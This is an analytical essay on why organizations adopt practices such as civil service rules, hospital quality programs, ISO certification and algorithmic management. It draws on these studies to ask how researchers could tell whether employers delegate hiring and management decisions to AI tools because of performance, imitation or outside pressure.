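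To partly distinguish the two accounts, a researcher should check whether organizations with little need of a practice became more likely to adopt it, as well as whether the gap between high and low need closed. In the example, the rate among quiet employers falls from 10% to 5%. If the tool had been gaining legitimacy, that rate should have risen, because employers with little to gain would have had a new reason to buy. A rise would not prove that the tool had gained legitimacy, however, since a price cut or a better product would also bring in these employers.

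In Anzia and Trounstine's larger record, adoptions surged between 1910 and 1919, slowed in the 1920s and picked up again only towards the end of that decade. This pattern does not fit a steady growth in legitimacy very well. Cities rarely dropped civil service, so the number of examples to follow kept growing, and most cities had still not adopted it by 1940. If each adoption made the next more likely, the pace should have kept rising.

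Public approval was not enough to make most cities adopt civil service rules quickly either. In 1936 the pollster George Gallup asked roughly 100,000 Americans whether governments should fill posts by patronage or by civil service, and about 88% chose civil service. In 1940 only 38% of the 1,371 cities whose status is known had it, and hundreds still lacked it in 1962. The poll measured only popularity with voters, which is not the same as legitimacy in the eyes of other city governments. Still, a reform can be respectable for a long time without most organizations adopting it.

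### Organized firefighters

Anzia and Trounstine studied city employees, whom earlier studies had largely ignored. Civil service gave employees secure jobs and took away one of elected officials' means of rewarding supporters. Employees should therefore have wanted it everywhere and obtained it where they were organized enough to press for it. Anzia and Trounstine measured organization using local branches of the International Association of Fire Fighters, a union founded in 1918 that had branches in more than 400 cities by 1940.

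Of the cities with civil service by 1940, 51% had a branch of the union, compared with 19% of those without. Large cities were more likely to have both, so the raw comparison is weak evidence of the union's influence. After adjusting for population, region, state law and the shares of residents who were foreign-born, illiterate or Black, Anzia and Trounstine found that a city with a branch was about 25 percentage points more likely to have civil service. The difference fell to 14 points when they compared cities only with others in the same state. Accounting for state also raised the share of variation that the model explained from 31% to 56%, so much depended on something that cities in the same state had in common. State legislation is an obvious candidate.

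They then followed cities from 1900 to 1940 and compared each with itself before and after its firefighters organized, after removing the national trend. Having a firefighters' branch was associated with an increase of about 20 percentage points in the likelihood of having civil service. The results also fit poorly with the performance explanation. Larger cities were more likely to adopt civil service, but cities that grew faster than others were not, as they should have been if growth had created problems that only civil service could solve.

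None of this proves that unions caused the reform. Secure employees find it easier to organize, so the reform could have led to the unions, and a change of mayor could have brought both. Anzia and Trounstine say their estimates are not causal effects and influence probably ran in both directions. They also report that branches predicted adoption one, two and five years later, and that all nine cities whose firefighters had organized by 1916 were near major mines or steelworks. This suggests that firefighters got the idea of organizing from miners and steelworkers, who had no particular stake in how a city hired its staff. But nine cities is a small sample, and mining employment predicted little about where branches formed after the 1920s.

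Individual cases make the union's influence more plausible. Firefighters in Salem, Oregon, dropped leaflets across the city in 1932 in support of a civil service ordinance. After Wyoming passed a civil service law for cities in 1933, the union branch in Casper declared that "our civil service bill took the hurdles against some pretty strong opposition". Washington's 1935 law requiring civil service for firefighters followed a model bill that the union had written. But the union can't have been the cause in many Iowa cities, which adopted civil service before their firefighters had a branch, after city leaders in Des Moines had campaigned for a state law allowing it.

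These findings complicate the two-stage pattern. The union appeared in 1918, shortly after the date at which Tolbert and Zucker's city traits stopped predicting adoption, so late adopters may have had a reason of their own that the 1983 study did not measure. Anzia and Trounstine did not test whether unions could explain why those traits stopped predicting adoption, but this explanation is at least as plausible as an unmeasured norm. The Washington case also makes it harder to separate mandate from local demand. The state law put coercive pressure on cities, but the legislature had taken its text from an organization of city employees.

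Organized employees do not fit neatly into any of the four explanations. They wanted civil service rules for their own benefit, not necessarily the city's. Similarly, a personnel department might favour automated screening because it makes a small staff look efficient or protects them from blame for a bad hire, even if the employer as a whole gains nothing. Recruiters whose jobs are at risk have reason to oppose it. A study that treats each employer as a single decision-maker will miss these conflicting interests and may mistake the result of an internal dispute for imitation.

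### Quality programs in hospitals

The city records show when each city adopted the reform but little about what it did with it. In *Customization Or Conformity?*, Westphal, Gulati and Shortell (1997) used survey and archival data on more than 2,700 US hospitals to study what hospitals actually adopted when they took up total quality management, a strategy for limiting errors and improving performance. Hospitals had considerable freedom over what to include in their programs. One that struggled with late laboratory results might build its program around the laboratory, while another might set up the same committees and training courses as other hospitals.

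*Customization Or Conformity?* reports that early adopters tailored quality programs to gain efficiency, while later adopters gained legitimacy by taking up the standard form. According to AcaWiki's summary of the study, the researchers expected hospitals whose practices more closely matched the pattern introduced by other adopters to gain more legitimacy but less efficiency, and the evidence supported this.

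They also expected that the more of a hospital's alliance partners had a quality program, the less standard its own program would be if it adopted early, and the more standard if it adopted late. They made the same predictions for hospitals that belonged to the same hospital system. Presumably the early adopters used their contacts to find out what had worked and adapted it, while the later ones used them to find out what a quality program was supposed to look like.

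The hospital study is better evidence for legitimacy than a predictor that weakens over time, because it measured legitimacy and efficiency directly. It also counts against the idea that late adopters copied earlier ones to learn from them. If the standard program had combined earlier hospitals' best discoveries, the hospitals that used it should have become more efficient.

But a hospital's circumstances could explain both its choice of program and its results. Tailoring takes skilled managers, who would probably have made the hospital more efficient anyway. It also takes time, which is worthwhile only if the possible gains are large. A hospital with little to gain might sensibly adopt the standard program late and get little from it, without the standard form being the cause.

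The study examines the adoption and content of a program, not who made decisions in hospitals, but it suggests a pattern to look for in AI delegation. Early buyers of a screening tool would change its criteria and cut-off scores to suit their own vacancies, while late buyers would keep the vendor's settings. Late buyers would then be letting the vendor decide what counts as a good applicant, as well as letting the tool rank applicants. Researchers who found this pattern would still need to check for a simpler cause, since vendors may stop offering customization once they have thousands of customers.

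### Why imitation gets the credit

The word "norm" in these studies can cover different kinds of pressure. Hospitals that adopted quality programs late followed the standard form, but that does not show where the standard came from or why they followed it. A hospital system's head office could have imposed it, which would be coercive pressure. Administrators could also have copied a famous hospital, which would be mimetic, or learned the same version in the same courses, which would be normative. Contact with earlier adopters is compatible with all three, especially inside a hospital system, where members share an owner.

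In *The Social Construction of Organizational Knowledge*, Mizruchi and Fein (1999) examined how published studies had used DiMaggio and Powell's 1983 paper. They found that researchers cited mimetic pressure disproportionately, and that those who reported evidence of it had often not ruled out coercive or normative pressure as the cause.

One likely reason is that imitation is the easiest pressure to test. It is usually measured by the number of peers that adopted earlier, which a researcher can count from a list of adopters and dates. To measure coercive pressure, the researcher has to find out what a parent company or a large customer demanded, perhaps in a contract that neither side will share.

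Suppose a bank tells its twenty subsidiaries to use a particular screening tool, and they comply over two years as their old contracts run out. No subsidiary copied another, but the data would look like imitation, because the chance that a subsidiary adopts the tool rises with the number of sister companies that already have. Adding the date of the parent's instruction to the analysis would show that the subsidiaries were following an order.

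Mizruchi and Fein's criticism means that the number of studies reporting imitation is a poor guide to how common it is compared with coercive and normative pressures, though it does not show that imitation is rare. A claim that firms adopt AI because they copy each other should rest on more than a correlation with what their peers did earlier.

### The record that AI delegation would need

A list of employers and the years they bought a screening tool would have the same weaknesses as the civil service record. It would show when each employer adopted the tool but not whether it delegated decisions to the tool, and readers would have to guess at mandates, internal politics and the size of the benefit. A better record would contain at least the following for each employer.

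| Entry | What it would help to establish |
|---|---|
| Separate dates for buying the tool, for making its ranking the default and for letting it reject applicants unreviewed | When the employer delegated decisions, as distinct from adopting a tool |
| The share of the tool's recommendations that staff overruled, year by year and by type of job | Whether human review is real, and whether staff ignore a tool the employer claims to use |
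| Applications per post and number of recruiters before the purchase | How much the employer stood to gain, before the tool changed the figures |
| Laws, contract terms and instructions from a parent company, with their dates | Whether someone required the change |
| Vendor, model, price and settings changed from the default | Whether similar employers responded to the same offer, and whether late buyers conform more |
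| Which earlier adopters the managers knew of, and what they knew about the results | Whether the employer copied to learn or to keep up appearances |
| Managers' training, professional associations and consultants | Whether the idea came through a profession |
| Who inside the organization asked for the tool and who opposed it | Whether one group gained at the expense of the rest |
| The date and reason if the employer stopped | Whether disappointing results lead to reversal |

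The overrule rate is the most important entry, but a low rate can mean either that reviewers click through without reading or that the tool is usually right. To tell which, an employer could occasionally have recruiters judge a random sample of applications without seeing the tool's ranking, then compare their choices with the ones they make when they can see it.

Researchers would have to start early. Anzia and Trounstine had some information on 1,674 cities, but they had to leave out 304 that were listed as having civil service in every available year with no adoption date. They had to approximate the year for another 331 that adopted after the yearbooks stopped printing dates. A survey of employers that begins after most of them have delegated decisions to AI will lose the early adopters in the same way, and their reasons matter most for testing the two-stage pattern. Asking managers years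 later why they bought a tool is a poor substitute, because by then they know which answer sounds responsible.

The record would also have to be large and include employers that never adopt. In the example of the 1,000 employers, a real difference between busy and quiet ones was only one standard error wide by the eleventh year. Making it two standard errors wide would take about 4,000 employers. With fewer, a researcher might find no difference among late adopters and conclude that they had stopped caring about the benefit, when they still cared but the sample was too small to show it.

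Records of when organizations abandoned a practice would fill the largest gap in this evidence. Cities so rarely repealed civil service rules that their history offers almost no evidence about why organizations give a practice up. The rules may have lasted because they worked, because they had become a norm or because the employees they protected defended them. In Scranton, Pennsylvania, for example, the firefighters' union prepared in 1926 to take legal steps against a mayor who threatened to dismiss firefighters to make room for his own hires. Some employers will presumably stop using an AI tool after a bad audit, while others with equally bad results keep using it. Comparing the two groups would be a more direct test of why they delegated decisions to AI than anything in the civil service record.

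## Adoption records: the ISO 9000 quality standard

Unlike cities, manufacturers have large customers who can insist that they adopt a practice, and many took up the ISO 9000 quality standard because a buyer told them to. By December 2009 organizations around the world held 1,064,785 certificates, according to Sampaio and Saraiva (2011), although the law did not require most of them to have one. The standard is therefore a good case for studying coercive pressure from customers, which is usually hidden in private contracts.

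### What a certificate covers

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO), based in Geneva, developed the standard, and auditors issued the first certificates in 1987. To be certified, a firm writes a manual of its procedures for purchasing, inspection, servicing and other work, and an outside auditor checks that it follows them. The certificate does not cover the quality of the firm's products, so a factory can make mediocre pumps and still hold one if it makes them the way its manual describes.

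Guler, Guillén and Macpherson (2002), in *Global Competition, Institutions, and the Diffusion of Organizational Practices*, put the average cost of certification at about $187,000 in 1996. The process took from nine months to more than two years. The certificate typically lasted three years, with regular audits during that time.

Firms had strong reasons to pay for certification. The European Union built the standard into its rules for showing that products met requirements, and many government agencies came to require it of their contractors. In a 1991 survey of large firms in five European countries, more than half required certified supplies.

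Researchers can also count ISO 9000 certificates, whereas adoption of looser practices such as total quality management is harder to count. ISO has published figures for each country since 1993. Britain already had a similar national standard, dating from 1979, and in September 1993 it held 28,096 of the world's 46,571 certificates, while China held 35. By 2009 China had 257,076, more than any other country. These figures measure adoption but do not show whether firms followed their manuals or who makes decisions.

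### Measuring the pressures in 85 countries

Guler and colleagues used the counts for 1993 to 1998 to estimate how strongly each kind of pressure affected the number of certificates in a country. They needed a measurable proxy for each pressure.

They measured coercive pressure by the size of government spending, since governments are large customers, and by the stock of foreign investment, since multinational companies often require certificates from local suppliers. They measured normative pressure by counting articles by each country's residents on engineering, manufacturing, operations and quality.

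Two further measures capture the influence of other countries. The first multiplies the number of certificates in each trading partner by the square of that partner's share of the country's trade, so that close partners count for much more. Germany had 24,055 certificates at the end of 1998. A country that did half its trade with Germany would score about 6,000 from that tie (0.25 × 24,055), and one that did a tenth would score about 240. The second gives weight to certificates in countries that trade the same kinds of products, even if they sell to different buyers. Two furniture exporters, for example, would count heavily in each other's scores because they compete.

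The table converts the study's estimates into the change in a country's certificates when one measure doubles and the others stay the same.

| Measure | Pressure it stands for | Change in certificates |
|---|---|---|
| Government spending as a share of the economy | Coercive, from the state | +38% |
| Foreign investment as a share of the economy | Coercive, from multinationals | +29% |
| Technical articles per inhabitant | Normative | +1%, which could be chance |
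| Certificates in trading partners | Coercive, normative or mimetic | +65% |
| Certificates in countries that trade the same products | Learning from competitors or keeping up with them | +11% |

Trade ties have the largest effect, but it is also the hardest to attribute to one pressure. An exporter may seek a certificate because its German customer insists, because its managers have adopted German ideas of a well-run factory, or because German firms look successful. Guler and colleagues acknowledge that trade ties can carry coercive, normative and mimetic pressures.

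The 65% is probably too high as well. Adding the two measures of other countries' influence reduced the growth in certificates that the model did not explain from about 59% a year to about 7%. But both measures include other countries' certificate counts, which rose almost everywhere, so they would reflect part of the effect of any worldwide cause, such as cheaper audits or more consultants selling the standard.

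The results for foreign investment and trading partners held up when Guler and colleagues changed their statistical method. The results for government spending and competing countries became too imprecise to rely on under one of the alternatives. Membership of the European Union made no measurable difference, which is some evidence against the coercive account, although many European firms had certified before the data began. The weak result for technical articles is poor evidence against normative pressure, because counting articles is a crude way to measure what engineers learn to expect of a factory, and the articles did predict certification in two of the alternative analyses.

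### Customers, governments and supply chains

Neumayer and Perkins (2004), in *Uneven geographies of organizational practice*, repeated the analysis for 130 countries between 1995 and 2001. Countries that exported more to the European Union and Japan, where certification was common, had more certificates. Foreign investment had a similar but less certain effect, and government involvement in the economy had no effect. This last result disagrees with the earlier study and leaves the influence of governments as customers in doubt, although Neumayer and Perkins used a different measure, an index that also covered state ownership of businesses. Both studies provide evidence that trade influenced certification.

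Neumayer and Perkins also tested whether firms certified where it was likely to benefit them. They expected firms with low productivity to gain most from better procedures. Countries with lower output per worker did have more certificates, but a doubling of output per worker went with only about 1% fewer certificates in the same year. Manufacturing mattered more. A country where manufacturing's share of the economy was ten percentage points higher had about 10% more certificates. This could be because manufacturers gain more from documented procedures, but their customers also demand certificates most often.

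They found that a country's count of certificates in one year strongly predicted its count in the next, but not so strongly that they thought firms were only copying each other. This is little evidence for or against imitation, because a certificate lasts three years and so most of the firms counted in one year will be counted again in the next.

National figures cannot show which firms supplied which customers. Corbett's *Global Diffusion of ISO 9000 Certification Through Supply Chains* (2006) used a survey of more than 5,000 firms in nine countries to test a common account of how the standard spread. In this account, European firms were certified first and then required their suppliers abroad to do the same, after which the standard spread within the suppliers' countries to firms that did not export to Europe. The survey results were consistent with the standard having spread partly in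 this way.

The last step could involve more than one pressure. Suppose a German carmaker requires a certificate from a seat maker in Thailand. If the seat maker requires one from its fabric mill, the mill is under coercive pressure even if it has never exported anything. A furniture factory may certify only because the seat maker looks modern and successful, which would be mimetic pressure. Thailand's national count, which rose from 9 in 1993 to 1,236 in 1998, would include all three firms without distinguishing them.

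A comparison with ISO 14001, a later standard for environmental management, supports the idea that customers helped spread ISO 9000. *A Spatiotemporal Analysis of the Global Diffusion of ISO 9000* (Albuquerque, Bronnenberg and Corbett, 2007) studied both standards in 56 countries over nine years. ISO 9000 spread mainly between neighbours and trading partners, while ISO 14001 spread mainly between neighbours and culturally similar countries. If firms had simply copied the foreign firms they knew best, both standards would probably have spread between the same countries.

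### Early and late influence on the environmental standard

ISO 14001 appeared in 1996 and covers procedures for managing a firm's environmental effects. Like ISO 9000, it is a standard for procedures, and it sets no limit on pollution beyond requiring firms to commit to obeying the law. Researchers have adoption counts from its first year, so they can compare early and late adoption, which they cannot do with the ISO 9000 figures.

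In *An Institutional Perspective on the Diffusion of International Management System Standards*, Delmas and Montes-Sancho (2011) followed 139 countries from 1996 to 2006. They split the period at the end of 2000, by which time half the members of the United Nations had at least one certificate. To measure a government's commitment to the environment, they combined ratings of how effective and accountable it was with the share of 13 environmental treaties it had ratified.

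Countries with more committed governments had more certificates in the early phase, but in the later phase the link was too weak to distinguish from chance. Delmas and Montes-Sancho concluded that coercive pressure matters most when a standard is new. This is plausible because the first firms to consider a standard have few others to copy, and a government can give them a reason to adopt it. The finding differs from the two-stage pattern in the civil service record, where outside expectations supposedly came later.

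The evidence for the change is weaker than it looks. The estimated effect of government commitment fell by 0.16, from 0.24 (standard error 0.12) to 0.08 (standard error 0.06). The standard error of the difference is therefore about 0.13, so the drop could easily be chance. The measure of commitment is also broad, so a competent democracy would score well on it whatever its officials thought of ISO 14001. Countries whose governments had helped to design the standard had more certificates in both phases, so government influence did not disappear altogether.

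The evidence that competitors became more important is much stronger. The effect of certificates in countries that trade the same products rose from 0.38 to 0.62, a difference of almost five standard errors. As with ISO 9000, this could reflect either learning or rivalry.

The study also found that environmental lawyers seem to have slowed adoption in the early phase, when countries with more environmental law firms per head had fewer certificates. American legal journals carried many warnings that an audit might uncover violations that a regulator could then punish. In an earlier survey by Delmas of US firms that had certified before 1999, 60% named possible penalties from voluntary disclosure as a constraint. The link with law firms disappeared in the later phase. Delmas and Montes-Sancho had expected this, because they thought lawyers would worry less once certified firms had gone several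 years without being sued. Caution about AI could fade in the same way, but a lack of lawsuits would be less reassuring, because applicants whom software wrongly rejects seldom find out.

### Whether certification paid

If certification raised profits, firms may have adopted it for that reason, without being pressured. In a survey reported by Quality Magazine, 84% of companies said they had earned a positive return on certification. However, IAAR, an association of the firms that issue certificates, commissioned the survey, and managers who have spent two years on a project are unlikely to say it was not worthwhile.

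Corbett, Montes-Sancho and Kirsch (2005), in *The Financial Impact of ISO 9000 Certification in the United States*, looked at company accounts instead. They paired each of 554 certified, publicly traded American manufacturers with an uncertified firm in the same industry. The two firms had to be similar in size and in return on assets (operating income divided by assets) two years before certification. They then compared how the firms in each pair developed.

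By the year of certification, the return of the median certified firm had risen by 1.0 percentage point relative to its match. Three years later the gap was 2.6 points. Corbett and colleagues tried six ways of choosing the comparison firms, and the median gap after three years ranged from 1.2 to 5.0 points, too large in every case to be put down to chance.

Most of the improvement seems to have come from lower costs. Three years after certification, the median firm's production costs had fallen by 2.1% of sales relative to its match. The results for sales growth depended on the starting year, and sales per dollar of assets did not improve. This suggests that the procedures helped inside the factory more than they attracted new customers. But a firm that certifies to keep an existing customer may not grow, so a customer may have forced the decision even where sales stayed flat.

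This is the best evidence that certification paid, but there is reason to doubt that it caused the whole gain. Much of the gap had opened by the year the firms were certified, and with the closest matching, no single one of the next three years brought a reliable further gain. Preparing for the audit may have improved the factories, or the firms that sought certification may already have been improving, perhaps under new managers.

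The gain is also suspiciously large. The median certified firm had assets of about $219 million, so 2.6 points would be worth about $5.7 million a year, some thirty times the average cost of a certificate. Written procedures may produce a gain that large, but it is more likely that the firms made other improvements at the same time.

Even if certification caused all of it, the three-year figure covers only 147 firms. The data ended in 1997, so these firms must have certified by 1994, when the standard was still new in the United States. Early adopters were the most likely to have had a problem that the standard solved. The figure is therefore weak evidence about firms that certified later because a customer required it.

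Results from other countries are less encouraging. Corbett and colleagues cite stock-market studies that found no effect in Brazil, and one of the two studies they cite from Spain also found none. A study of the Basque region found that more profitable firms were more likely to certify, but that certification did not make them more profitable.

They also say that nobody before them had produced hard evidence on the financial effects. By December 2001, more than 560,000 sites had been certified. Some managers may have judged correctly from their own experience that certification would pay, but they could not have relied on published proof.

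### What buyers learn from a certificate

A certificate can be valuable to a firm even if the procedures improve nothing, because buyers can use it to identify suppliers that were already well run. Suppose a contract is worth $300,000 to the supplier that wins it. A well-run supplier already has most of the procedures and can certify for $100,000. A badly run one would have to spend $400,000, so it doesn't certify. The buyer can then safely prefer certified suppliers without inspecting any of them.

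Suppose lenient auditors let the chaotic supplier get certified for $150,000. Both suppliers then have the certificate, so it no longer helps the buyer choose between them. Neither can drop it while the buyer still insists on one, so a requirement that began as a useful shortcut can survive when it is no longer informative.

Corbett and colleagues cite Terlaak and King, who argued that ISO 9000 serves as a signal of this kind and found partial support in data on sales growth. But sales would also grow faster after certification if buyers learned nothing from the certificate and merely refused to deal with firms that lacked one.

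The number of firms that held certificates without following the procedures is uncertain. Corbett and colleagues mention anecdotal evidence that some firms took the principles seriously while others did the minimum needed to pass. They also cite a study in which auditors differed noticeably in how they interpreted ISO 14001, and a survey in which firms that went beyond the requirements of ISO 9000 gained more from it. This evidence suggests some decoupling between certification and practice. A customer that asks for a certificate but never visits the factory gives its supplier little reason to do more than pass the audit.

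### From certified procedures to delegated decisions

Large customers could spread AI in the same way. Suppose an employer that hires through twenty staffing agencies tells them all to put candidates through its scoring software and submit only those who score above 70. The agencies would then be delegating the first selection to the software, whether or not their own recruiters choose better. The employer could just as easily require a person to read every application, and that rule would also spread to all twenty agencies.

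But a customer can check a supplier's certificate much more easily than it can check who makes the supplier's decisions. An agency, for example, might buy the scoring software, show the employer the invoice and let its recruiters work as before. Customers' demands should therefore spread the purchase of AI more reliably than they spread delegation. The exception is a demand that a supplier can meet only by delegating, such as a shortlist from 5,000 applications within an hour.

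ISO 9000 also left decisions with the people who already made them. It required a firm to write down how its inspectors accept or reject a part. If the firm let its certificate lapse, it lost some customers but still had its inspectors. An employer that has replaced its recruiters with software can't return to its old way of hiring as easily.

AI also changes much faster than factory procedures. A three-year certificate makes sense if the work stays roughly the same between audits, but a vendor may replace the model behind a screening tool within months, and a test of the old version is then weak evidence about the new one. Research on whether a practice is profitable has the same problem. Corbett and colleagues published their results eight years after their data ended, and those results still applied to much the same kind of procedures. A study of AI that took as long would describe tools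 no longer in use.

ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission published ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for managing AI, in December 2023. It works like ISO 9000. An organization sets up procedures for the AI systems it develops or uses, and an outside auditor can certify that it follows them. It is too early to say how much customers' demands are driving the standard's spread. Even with eleven years of counts for ISO 14001, Delmas and Montes-Sancho could not fully separate the effects of the different pressures.

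Dated contracts that require ISO/IEC 42001 certification would be better evidence of customer pressure than a rising number of certificates. So would suppliers certifying soon after their largest customer starts to ask for it. If firms with no such customers certify just as quickly, imitation, professional advice or a wish to reassure regulators would be more likely causes.

The number of certificates also would not measure how many decisions organizations have delegated. A firm that uses AI only for advice could obtain one, and so could a firm whose software rejects applicants without human review. An auditor can confirm that the second firm follows its written rule of rejecting everyone who scores below 60, but it is much harder to audit whether 60 is a sensible cut-off.

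## What employer surveys show about delegated decisions and felt pressure

Researchers have to ask managers and workers whether software sets staff shifts, because employers don't get a certificate for it that researchers could count, as factories do when they pass an ISO 9000 audit. Some researchers have also asked people how much pressure they feel to use AI. The answers mostly show which tools employers have and what their staff think of them. The records of a company that screens applicants for many employers are more direct evidence of the decisions themselves.

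### Fifteen uses in six countries

In 2024 the OECD surveyed 6,047 mid-level managers by telephone about algorithmic management, the use of software to do all or part of a manager's work of instructing, monitoring or evaluating workers. The managers worked at firms with at least 20 employees. The OECD's *Algorithmic management in the workplace* (2025) presents the survey, and its *How widespread is algorithmic management in workplaces?* summarizes the results.

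The managers heard a list of 15 uses and said which ones their firm had software for. Four uses instruct workers, for example by allocating schedules or assigning clients. Seven monitor them, from recording working time to analysing the tone of their calls. The last four evaluate them by setting targets, rewarding good performance, sanctioning poor performance or keeping a leaderboard. A firm with software for at least one use counted as an adopter.

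| Country | At least one use | Instructing | Monitoring | Evaluating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 90% | about 90% | about 90% | about 90% |
| France, Germany, Italy and Spain (average) | 79% | 69% | 67% | 35% |
| Japan | 40% | 25% | 32% | 11% |

These figures measure adoption, defined broadly enough to include software that has no AI and even software that only collects data on workers. A firm counts as an adopter whether it uses an electronic time clock, which makes no decisions, or a program that assigns every driver's route without a dispatcher. The OECD also asked managers whether they had used each tool in the past month, but a manager who opens a scheduling program every morning may accept its roster or rewrite it.

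### How 79% and 9% can both be right

Other surveys have produced much lower figures. *Implications of algorithmic management for work, employment and social dialogue* (Riso, Adăscăliței and Oosterwijk, 2025) compares eight surveys, including the OECD's. Another of the eight, conducted in 2024 by the EU's agency for safety and health at work, covered more than 41,000 European workplaces. Only 9% used technology to allocate tasks, working time or shifts automatically, and 7% used it to monitor workers' performance or behaviour. Riso and colleagues attribute the OECD's higher figures to its focus on larger firms in selected countries and its longer list of tools.

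A survey that counts firms with any of the 15 uses will usually find far more adopters than one that asks about only two. Suppose 10% of firms have software for each use, and having one tool makes a firm no more likely to have another. Then 79% of firms have at least one of the 15 (1 − 0.9¹⁵), which matches the OECD's European average, but only 19% have at least one of any two. In reality, firms that have one tool are more likely to have others, so if 79% have at least one, many of the tools are probably more common than 10%.

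The European Commission's *Study exploring the context, challenges, opportunities, and trends in algorithmic management* (2025), carried out by the research agency Visionary Analytics, falls in between. It put the share at one workplace in four, according to Desmarais, in *1 in 4 European workplaces make decisions with algorithms and AI*. As Desmarais describes it, the figure covers workplaces that use algorithms or AI to automate decisions managers traditionally made, so a time clock would not count. This narrower definition is probably the main reason the figure is lower than the OECD's 79%. The study's evidence also stops in September 2023, but adoption can't have tripled by the following year. The Commission's figure is a better guide to delegation, though a manager may still check an "automated" decision.

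The European Commission's Joint Research Centre interviewed 70,316 workers across the EU in 2024 and 2025 and asked whether automatic systems managed them "with little or no human input". Riso and colleagues report that 24% said such a system allocated their working time or shifts, 21% said one allocated their tasks, and 7% said a poor performance rating could automatically cancel a shift.

*Algorithmic management in European workplaces* (2026), a report by Eurofound, the EU's agency for living and working conditions, draws on the large survey that comes closest to asking about delegation. In that survey, 10% of employees said that a computer program determined their working hours, 18% that one allocated their tasks and 19% that one monitored their performance. The answers depend heavily on the wording of the question. They are also limited by what employees can see. A warehouse worker who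 gets her roster on her phone, for example, cannot tell how much work a supervisor put into it.

Such systems can affect a quarter of workers even if far fewer than a quarter of workplaces use them, because large employers use them more. If one workplace in ten has rostering software and employs 30 people, while the other nine employ ten each, the software reaches 10% of workplaces and 25% of workers. The share of workplaces is the right figure for studying how a practice spreads between organizations, but judging how many people it affects requires the share of workers.

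### What the gaps between countries suggest

The share of firms using tools that instruct workers is about 21 percentage points higher in America than in Europe. For tools that evaluate workers, the gap is 55 points. Whatever holds European firms back therefore has more effect on tools that could influence pay or discipline. Data protection law is an obvious possible cause, and if it is responsible, coercive pressure is slowing delegation in Europe.

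Japan complicates this because EU law does not apply to its employers, yet evaluation tools are only about a third as common there as monitoring tools, compared with about half as common in the four European countries. The OECD lists regulation, the attitudes of firms and workers, and negotiation between them as possible reasons why firms avoid the more consequential tools. It also describes Japan's business sector as less digitalized, which would reduce the use of every kind of tool.

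The performance explanation could also account for these gaps if American firms have more to gain or pay less for the software. Imitation could too, since an American manager has more adopters to copy, but it would not explain how the United States first got ahead. Six countries, four of them nearly identical in overall adoption, are too few to tell these explanations apart.

More than three-quarters of the American managers said their firm had software for ten or more of the 15 uses. About a tenth reported none, and very few reported between one and seven. If firms judged each tool on its merits, many would have two or three. Firms seem more likely to be buying packages that do nearly everything, so an employer might acquire a tool for sanctioning workers without deciding to, because it came with the rostering software. Some managers may also have simply said yes to every question on the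 telephone.

In all six countries, firms that had adopted none of the tools gave cost as their main reason. The second most common reason was a lack of skills in the United States and staff resistance in the other five countries. Cost fits the performance explanation best, because it suggests that these firms compared the price with what they expected to gain. Staff resistance resembles the American firefighters' campaign for civil service rules, except that these employees oppose the adoption of a practice.

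Stated reasons deserve some caution, because a manager is more likely to blame the price than to admit that the firm is waiting for its rivals to go first. These are also reasons for not adopting, and firms that did adopt may have had quite different ones. The American ranking is particularly uncertain. If the interviews were spread evenly over the six countries, only about 100 American managers worked for non-adopters, so each percentage has a margin of error of up to ten points.

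Across the six countries, 60% of managers who use the tools said the software had improved the quality of their decisions. They were judging their own work, and executives' reports of productivity gains have the same weakness. But 28% said it was unclear who was accountable for a wrong decision, and 27% could not follow the software's logic. Both problems make errors harder to detect and correct, so they are warning signs of unsafe delegation.

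Nearly 90% of managers said their firm had at least one measure to govern the tools, most often written guidelines. Guidelines are also the easiest measure to adopt without changing how the work is done. The OECD says more research is needed on whether any of these measures work.

Governments also seem to push employers towards some of these tools. Riso and colleagues report that 35% of workers in financial services and 31% in transport said a computer program monitored their performance, compared with 18% of all EU workers. They suggest that rules on insider trading and transport safety may be part of the reason. If so, the monitoring is partly a response to coercive pressure. But a firm that must record drivers' hours can do so without letting software decide who drives.

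### Turning felt pressure into numbers

Some researchers ask people directly about coercive, mimetic and normative pressure, whereas the cause of adoption has to be inferred from prevalence surveys. Respondents rate how far they agree with statements such as "citizen demands drive the adoption of new technologies", usually on a scale from 1 to 7. The researchers combine related statements into a score for each pressure. They then fit a path model, a set of equations that estimates how strongly each score predicts an outcome with the other scores held constant.

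The results are standardized coefficients. A coefficient of 0.2 means that respondents whose pressure score is one standard deviation higher have outcome scores that are, on average, 0.2 standard deviations higher. The arrows in a path model usually point from pressure to outcome, but the researcher chooses their direction, and a model with the arrows reversed may fit the data equally well.

*Making Sense of AI Benefits* (Madan and Ashok, 2024) applied this method to 272 responses from Canadian federal, provincial and municipal government, collected between April and June 2022, before the release of ChatGPT. The outcome was how far respondents agreed that AI would help their organization, for example by improving its decisions or speeding up applications. The study did not use adoption or delegation as an outcome.

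| Pressure | Coefficient for perceived benefits | Distinguishable from chance? |
|---|---|---|
| Demands and expectations of citizens | 0.21 | Yes |
| Politicians, ministries and oversight bodies | 0.02 | No |
| Mimetic | 0.07 | No |
| Normative | 0.06 | No |
| Consultants, directly | 0.04 | No |

Madan and Ashok classify citizens' demands as coercive pressure because public bodies need to satisfy the public to stay legitimate. But an agency that turns to AI because people want faster answers is also trying to perform better. So the one pressure that stood out fits the performance explanation about as well as the coercive one. Madan and Ashok conclude that demand drives the early stages of adoption, and they expect mimetic and normative pressure to matter more once AI is widespread. This is the two-stage pattern, which a single survey cannot test.

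It is also unclear whether citizens' demands mattered more than imitation. Only one of the two coefficients was statistically significant, but the difference between them could easily be due to chance. It is 0.14, with a standard error of at least 0.11.

The measure of mimetic pressure further weakens the comparison, because its combined score gives little information about whether Canadian agencies copy each other. Only one of its three statements is about competition with peer organizations. The other two are about economic and population changes driving the adoption of new technologies, which could happen at an agency that never looks at its peers. Of the three, the statement about peers had the weakest correlation with perceived benefits, at 0.10.

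### Consultants as a source of every pressure

Consultants could spread a practice through all three pressures by persuading a minister to demand it, telling one agency what another has done, and teaching officials at conferences what a modern agency should look like. Madan and Ashok found that respondents who said consultants drove the adoption of new technology also reported more mimetic pressure (0.32), political pressure (0.32), normative pressure (0.29) and pressure from citizens (0.13). They concluded that consultants help to generate all four pressures.

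Their interviews with 38 people, most of them public servants, describe how this happens. One official said that contractors pitched directly to political leaders, and "then that pressures us in government". Another described consultants showing executives a case study of a Californian municipality that had supposedly saved 50% over three years. The official experiences the first as coercive pressure, an instruction from above, and the second as mimetic pressure, an example to follow, but both began with a sales pitch. Officials who report either kind of pressure may not know its source.

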